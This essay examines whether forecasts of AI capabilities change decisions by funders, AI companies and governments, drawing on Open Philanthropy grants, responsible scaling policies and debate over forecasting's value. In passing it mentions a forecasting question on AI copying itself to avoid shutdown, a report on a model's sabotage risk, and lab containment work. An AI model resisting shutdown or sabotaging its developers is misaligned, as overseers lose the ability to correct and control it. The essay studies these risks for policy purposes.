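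Randomised trials don't rely on a company's account of itself, but the result of a single trial may not apply elsewhere. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed an earlier METR trial of AI assistance. If the effect of that assistance varies between settings as much as effects in medical and economic trials do, repeating the trial could show anything from a large speed-up to a large slowdown, even with no further progress in AI. The biology trial's result may not apply elsewhere either, because the trial took place in one laboratory with one group of volunteers.

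The record may be mixed because AI has large effects quickly where people can use its output straight away, as with computer code or a chatbot subscription, and more slowly where the work also needs manual skill, equipment or other people's cooperation. Cotra's milestones for 2026 fit this pattern, since AI was much further ahead on those in mathematics than on those in organising events. There are too few cases to be confident, but this explanation gives forecasters something more specific to consider than a general rule that benchmarks exaggerate real-world effects.

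Researchers can also measure the effect of a better model directly. In another pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Repeating this test with each new model would show whether models with higher benchmark scores help their users more, at least on that task.

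The drawback of such trials is that their results arrive late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the trial ended. A government that relies on them will usually be looking at last year's models. To prepare for next year's models, it still has to forecast what a new trial would find, and even the superforecasters predicted a 16% success rate with AI when the actual rate was 5.2%.

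## How funders, companies and governments use these forecasts

The last of the six premises is that the decision-maker acts on the forecast. It holds only if an organisation made a different choice because of a forecast, which is harder to document than commissioning or citing one. Commissions and citations are easy to find, but the best public example of a changed choice is a single grant programme, where the forecasts were one of several reasons for the change.

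### Why Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has made forecasting grants since 2015 and turned forecasting into a separate programme in 2023. By 2025, it counted 31 grants worth more than $44 million. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* describes two of them, totalling $10.08 million over three years, which funded the institute partly to find early warning signs of existential risks. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI forecasting research* lists smaller grants, including $610,000 to the company Mantic to improve AI forecasters and apply them to AI governance, and $200,000 to the Swift Centre for forecasting workshops with UK policymakers.

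Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, argues that major decisions in fields such as national security often rest on intuition or vague language. Giving a number makes clear whether "probably" means 60% or 90%, and lets people check later whose forecasts were right. In February 2024, the organisation's forecasting programme said it aimed to get more decision-makers to adopt forecasting and to produce accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly influence their choices. The organisation's grantmakers also predict how their grants will turn out, but those predictions test the grantmakers' judgement and have little to do with benchmark scores.

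For the forecasts commissioned in 2019, only the purchase is documented, not any use in decisions. Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind $121,124 to work with Metaculus on the AI tournament, and a separate Open Philanthropy contract gave Metaculus $100,000 for work on forecasting machine learning. Prieto graded the forecasts but named no decision they had changed. In a comment on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, a participating forecaster guessed that the tournament had significantly improved almost no important decisions. He was outside the foundation, but nobody seems to have published a counterexample.

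Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It gives no reason on the fund's page and says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. It may have closed the fund because it now values forecasting less, or only to reorganize its grantmaking. Either way, proposals to forecast AI progress probably now have to compete more directly with other work on AI.

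### The grant programme that cited a forecast

In late 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for new benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. It wanted tests whose results people could extrapolate to predict when agents would be able to replace workers in major professions, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up research. It closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants.

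Results from FRI's 2022 tournament were one reason for the call. Open Philanthropy reported in a footnote that the third of participants most concerned about AI gave a median 7.5% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best scores in 2030 to be about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU, so the actual scores couldn't show which group was right about the risk.

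A second footnote cited FRI's adversarial collaboration as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests could do better. The collaboration asked participants whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The concerned group's median forecast was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%.

In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, FRI's chief executive writes that FRI was told the tournament had played a role in the "launch and conception" of the call. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the footnotes support him. It is less clear whether the forecasts changed what Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy's main argument was that almost no existing benchmark tested the difficult, open-ended tasks of real professions, which anyone could see by reading the benchmarks. Cotra, who drafted most of the text, and Prieto, who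 helped develop the ideas, already thought a good deal about AI forecasting and might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

The forecasts were useful here even though they were much too low, because the argument depended only on the two groups agreeing. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023, months before Open Philanthropy cited a forecast of 89% for 2030. A test designer who relied on that forecast would have greatly overestimated how long MMLU would stay useful.

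Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a companion call for research on what language models might soon do. It asked for expert forecasts, especially conditional ones, which predict real-world effects if AI reaches a given capability. It explained that the right approach to policy and safety depends crucially on what these systems could do in the near term. That is a good reason to commission forecasts, but it doesn't show that anyone later used them.

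A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* claims that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have probably redirected more charitable money in recent years than any other research. This is a guess, and these forecasts predict dates rather than benchmark scores. But if it is right, the most influential forecasts are of a kind that AI Impacts' surveys found can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded.

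### Forecasts in the companies' safety frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, which named levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

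A company following such a framework needs to know what its model can do now and benefits from knowing what the next one will do. OpenAI (2023) described the first version of its framework as a set of processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), opens by describing OpenAI's approach to "tracking and preparing for" dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not say in either phrase whose forecasts it would use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet regulatory obligations, covers "external expert input", which could include forecasts but could also mean advice on running tests.

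Anthropic has been unusually open about how hard forecasting is. Its first policy said that a model that passed its tests should be far enough below the danger level that a sixfold increase in scale wouldn't reach it. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin. It explained that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk was minimal at the time but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

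Even a reliable buffer would have bought less time than it seems. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes

12 × ln 6 / ln 9 = 9.8 months.

If the pace of growth doubles, it takes less than five. The company in the earlier example needed 18 months to build its safeguard.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, includes a forecast in its definition of a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, for reasons that plausibly include the automation. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the annual growth factor, so in Anthropic's example, ninefold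 growth becomes 81-fold.

This makes the threshold very sensitive to the expected rate. Suppose the fastest past rate was ninefold growth and AI progress reaches 100-fold. If Anthropic had expected ninefold growth, the threshold is 81-fold, so progress has more than doubled. If it had expected 12-fold growth, the threshold is 144-fold, and Anthropic hasn't crossed it by this test. An outside panel could supply the expected rate before anyone knew the result, which would make the rate harder to adjust afterwards.

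The public can't verify whether outside forecasts already influence these policies. FRI's chief executive says FRI has informed decisions on leading companies' safety policies, mostly on biological and cybersecurity risks, but can't share the details. One reader answered that the companies would probably have behaved the same without FRI, and another that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the policies worse. The chief executive replied that superforecasters and domain experts have mostly agreed on the narrower risks FRI advises on.

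### Acting on test results instead

A company can rely less on forecasts by promising to take specific actions if a test shows that a model has a given capability. Holden Karnofsky calls such rules "if-then commitments". They are appealing because people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do if a model passes a test.

OpenAI applied the rule quickly in August 2026. After testing Astra internally over a few days and consulting experts, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. The safeguards took longer than the tests. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment, partly because of a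 recent security incident involving Hugging Face.

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work, and somebody has to forecast how early that is. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous when AI reaches a time horizon of 32 hours, and the safeguard takes eight months to build. The company should start when the horizon reaches

32 / 2^(8 / doubling time in months).

That is 8 hours if the horizon doubles every four months and 16 hours if it doubles every eight months. The table shows how much warning each trigger gives.

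| Start building at | Warning if horizon doubles every 4 months | Warning if horizon doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 months | 16 months |
| 16 hours | 4 months | 8 months |

A company that expects slow progress and chooses 16 hours will finish four months late if progress is fast. One that chooses 8 hours will at worst finish eight months early. The choice still depends on a forecast, but only of the growth rate over the next few months, which is easier to predict than a date years away.

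Sudden jumps in capability shorten the warning a trigger gives. METR's record time horizon went from under five hours to about 12 between two versions of Claude Opus. A similar jump past the 8-hour trigger would leave less than six months before models reached 32 hours, even if progress then continued at the expected pace.

Tests can also stop giving clear results. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and this made the exact threshold less important. Open Philanthropy wrote in a heading of its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for better tests that capability evaluations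 are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

A company that controls its model can make up for a late trigger by delaying the model until the safeguard is ready. A good forecast can help it avoid that delay. But the company has to be willing to wait, which competition makes harder. In the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following unilaterally and unconditionally. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that employees had told him to hold the company to its earlier policy as an explicit commitment. The last premise, that somebody acts, can therefore fail for test results as well as for forecasts.

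### What governments have done

Governments usually can't delay a private company's model without a law, so advance warning matters more to them. US intelligence agencies have commissioned forecasts since at least the 2011 IARPA tournament. Open Philanthropy later gave a grant to ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, to support INFER, a forecasting site for US policy questions. INFER was a predecessor of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

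A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* asked in 2024 who read INFER's reports, whether its question writers understood the policy options, and whether it had regular contact with senior officials. These are the right questions, but forecasters can't find out the answers. The forecaster who doubted the Metaculus tournament's influence also found INFER's visible impact underwhelming for its cost. He acknowledged that private influence might make up for this, but was sceptical.

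FRI's chief executive gives more recent examples. He says FRI has presented to, or is in contact with, the US Congressional Budget Office, the US government's AI testing centre and the UK's science and technology department, and that the ForecastBench results interested senior US national security officials. The International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments, cites FRI's research, as do RAND reports. These examples show that officials and their advisers know about the forecasts, but none of them is a law, budget or hiring plan known to have changed because of the forecasts.

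The use of AI measurement methods is easier to trace than the use of forecasts, perhaps partly because an institute can adopt a test format without agreeing on what the scores will be next year. For example, Open Philanthropy noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was using METR's standard format for test tasks.

### The case against funding forecasting

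*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) is the strongest published case against funding forecasting. Its author is a former number-one forecaster on Manifold who had also made money on real-money markets. He estimates that the effective altruism movement alone has spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years of its members' time on forecasting. After that much investment, he says, forecasting can't be excused as a new field, and funders who make risky bets have to drop the ones that fail.

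He argues that people who ask how forecasting could improve decisions are wrong to start with a tool and then look for a problem it could solve. If organisations found forecasts useful, he says, they would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but funders have mostly paid for platforms and software. He sees little evidence that a forecast has led to a demonstrably better decision, whereas other charitable causes have results such as hens freed from cages, malaria deaths prevented and AI laws passed. He suspects that forecasting survives because the sort of people who fund it find it fun.

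The $100 million is his own rough figure, more than twice what Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme had reported by 2025, though other donors and investors have also contributed. The argument doesn't depend on the exact sum, and other insiders agree with much of it. A practitioner writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that even organisations that champion forecasting rarely change decisions because of it. He had his own stake, different from the Manifold trader's, because he had struggled to keep funding for delivering forecasts while tens of millions went to research and platforms.

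The organiser of AI Digest's survey for 2026 also says its impact is unclear, in a comment on the copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* posted to the forum LessWrong. But the survey took only 18 hours to set up. A survey that takes so little time to set up needs to improve very few decisions to be worth running, so the argument against expensive platforms doesn't apply to every kind of forecasting.

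### What the defenders say

The main reply is that influence is hard to see. FRI's chief executive compares FRI with think tanks and with research groups such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread among many users. He says most of FRI's best examples of influence are confidential and that FRI has shown them mainly to its funders. Critics respond that funded organisations should have to prove their impact, and that being cited or consulted doesn't show the effect was good.

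Some influence on policy is certainly confidential, but an organisation with no influence could also claim that its influence is confidential. Funders can check this claim when outsiders can't, and they could publish a summary of the decisions they verified without naming the decision-makers.

An economist who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies suggested measuring the use of forecasts directly, by tracking which parts of an organisation's budget they inform and how much they change the spending. She and her colleagues could name organisations with combined budgets of over $100 billion a year that are interested in forecasts, though she thinks the vast majority won't do anything substantive with them. If forecasts informed even 1% of that money, or $1 billion, they would have to make that spending 10% more effective for one year to repay $100 million.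 The sceptic distrusts such calculations because people are bad at estimating small percentages. The economist didn't know of any randomised trials of forecasting's effect on decisions, but she was working on one that could supply better numbers.

Others blame the choice of questions. Public tournaments attract players with questions that are fun to forecast, but one commenter on the 2024 programme says policymakers' questions are usually far more boring and probably shouldn't be public. FRI's chief executive says decision-makers most often want to know what a policy would change, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking. Prediction markets handle such questions badly. FRI's biosecurity study compared the risk with and without safeguards, which is closer to what he describes than a forecast of the best FrontierMath score.

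Another defence is that institutions have no routine for turning a probability into an action. Forecasters often can't see the confidential documents that matter, and nobody has said in advance what the organisation would do in response to a 30% forecast. FRI's chief executive hopes AI forecasters will make forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and let officials add confidential material themselves. Even then, somebody would have to decide what probability should trigger action.

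He also concedes that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities is underwhelming, and that forecasting has had far less impact than he had long hoped. Another critic noted that nearly all his examples concern AI, and argued that funders should therefore compare FRI with other AI safety work, which is a harder standard. The chief executive broadly agreed.

### Whether forecasts feed a race

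Public forecasts could also do harm. A company might treat a predicted score as a target, or speed up because a forecast suggests its rivals are about to pull ahead. The documented complaints, however, are mostly about benchmarks rather than forecasts. Before inviting proposals for agent benchmarks, Open Philanthropy considered whether such benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI and judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) later complained that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. One was about $1 million to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark.

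Developers can optimise for a good benchmark whether or not anybody forecasts the score, so the forecast's effect on progress is hard to isolate. Even if progress were faster on benchmarks with public forecasts, that wouldn't show the forecasts had caused it, because forecast organisers choose benchmarks that companies already care about.

There is better evidence that expectations about rivals affect safety policy. Anthropic loosened a commitment in its framework partly because, it explains, a developer that paused might let less careful ones set the pace. It says this situation hasn't yet arisen, but "it looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". This prediction was Anthropic's own judgement about its competitors, and the company published no probability that anyone could later score.
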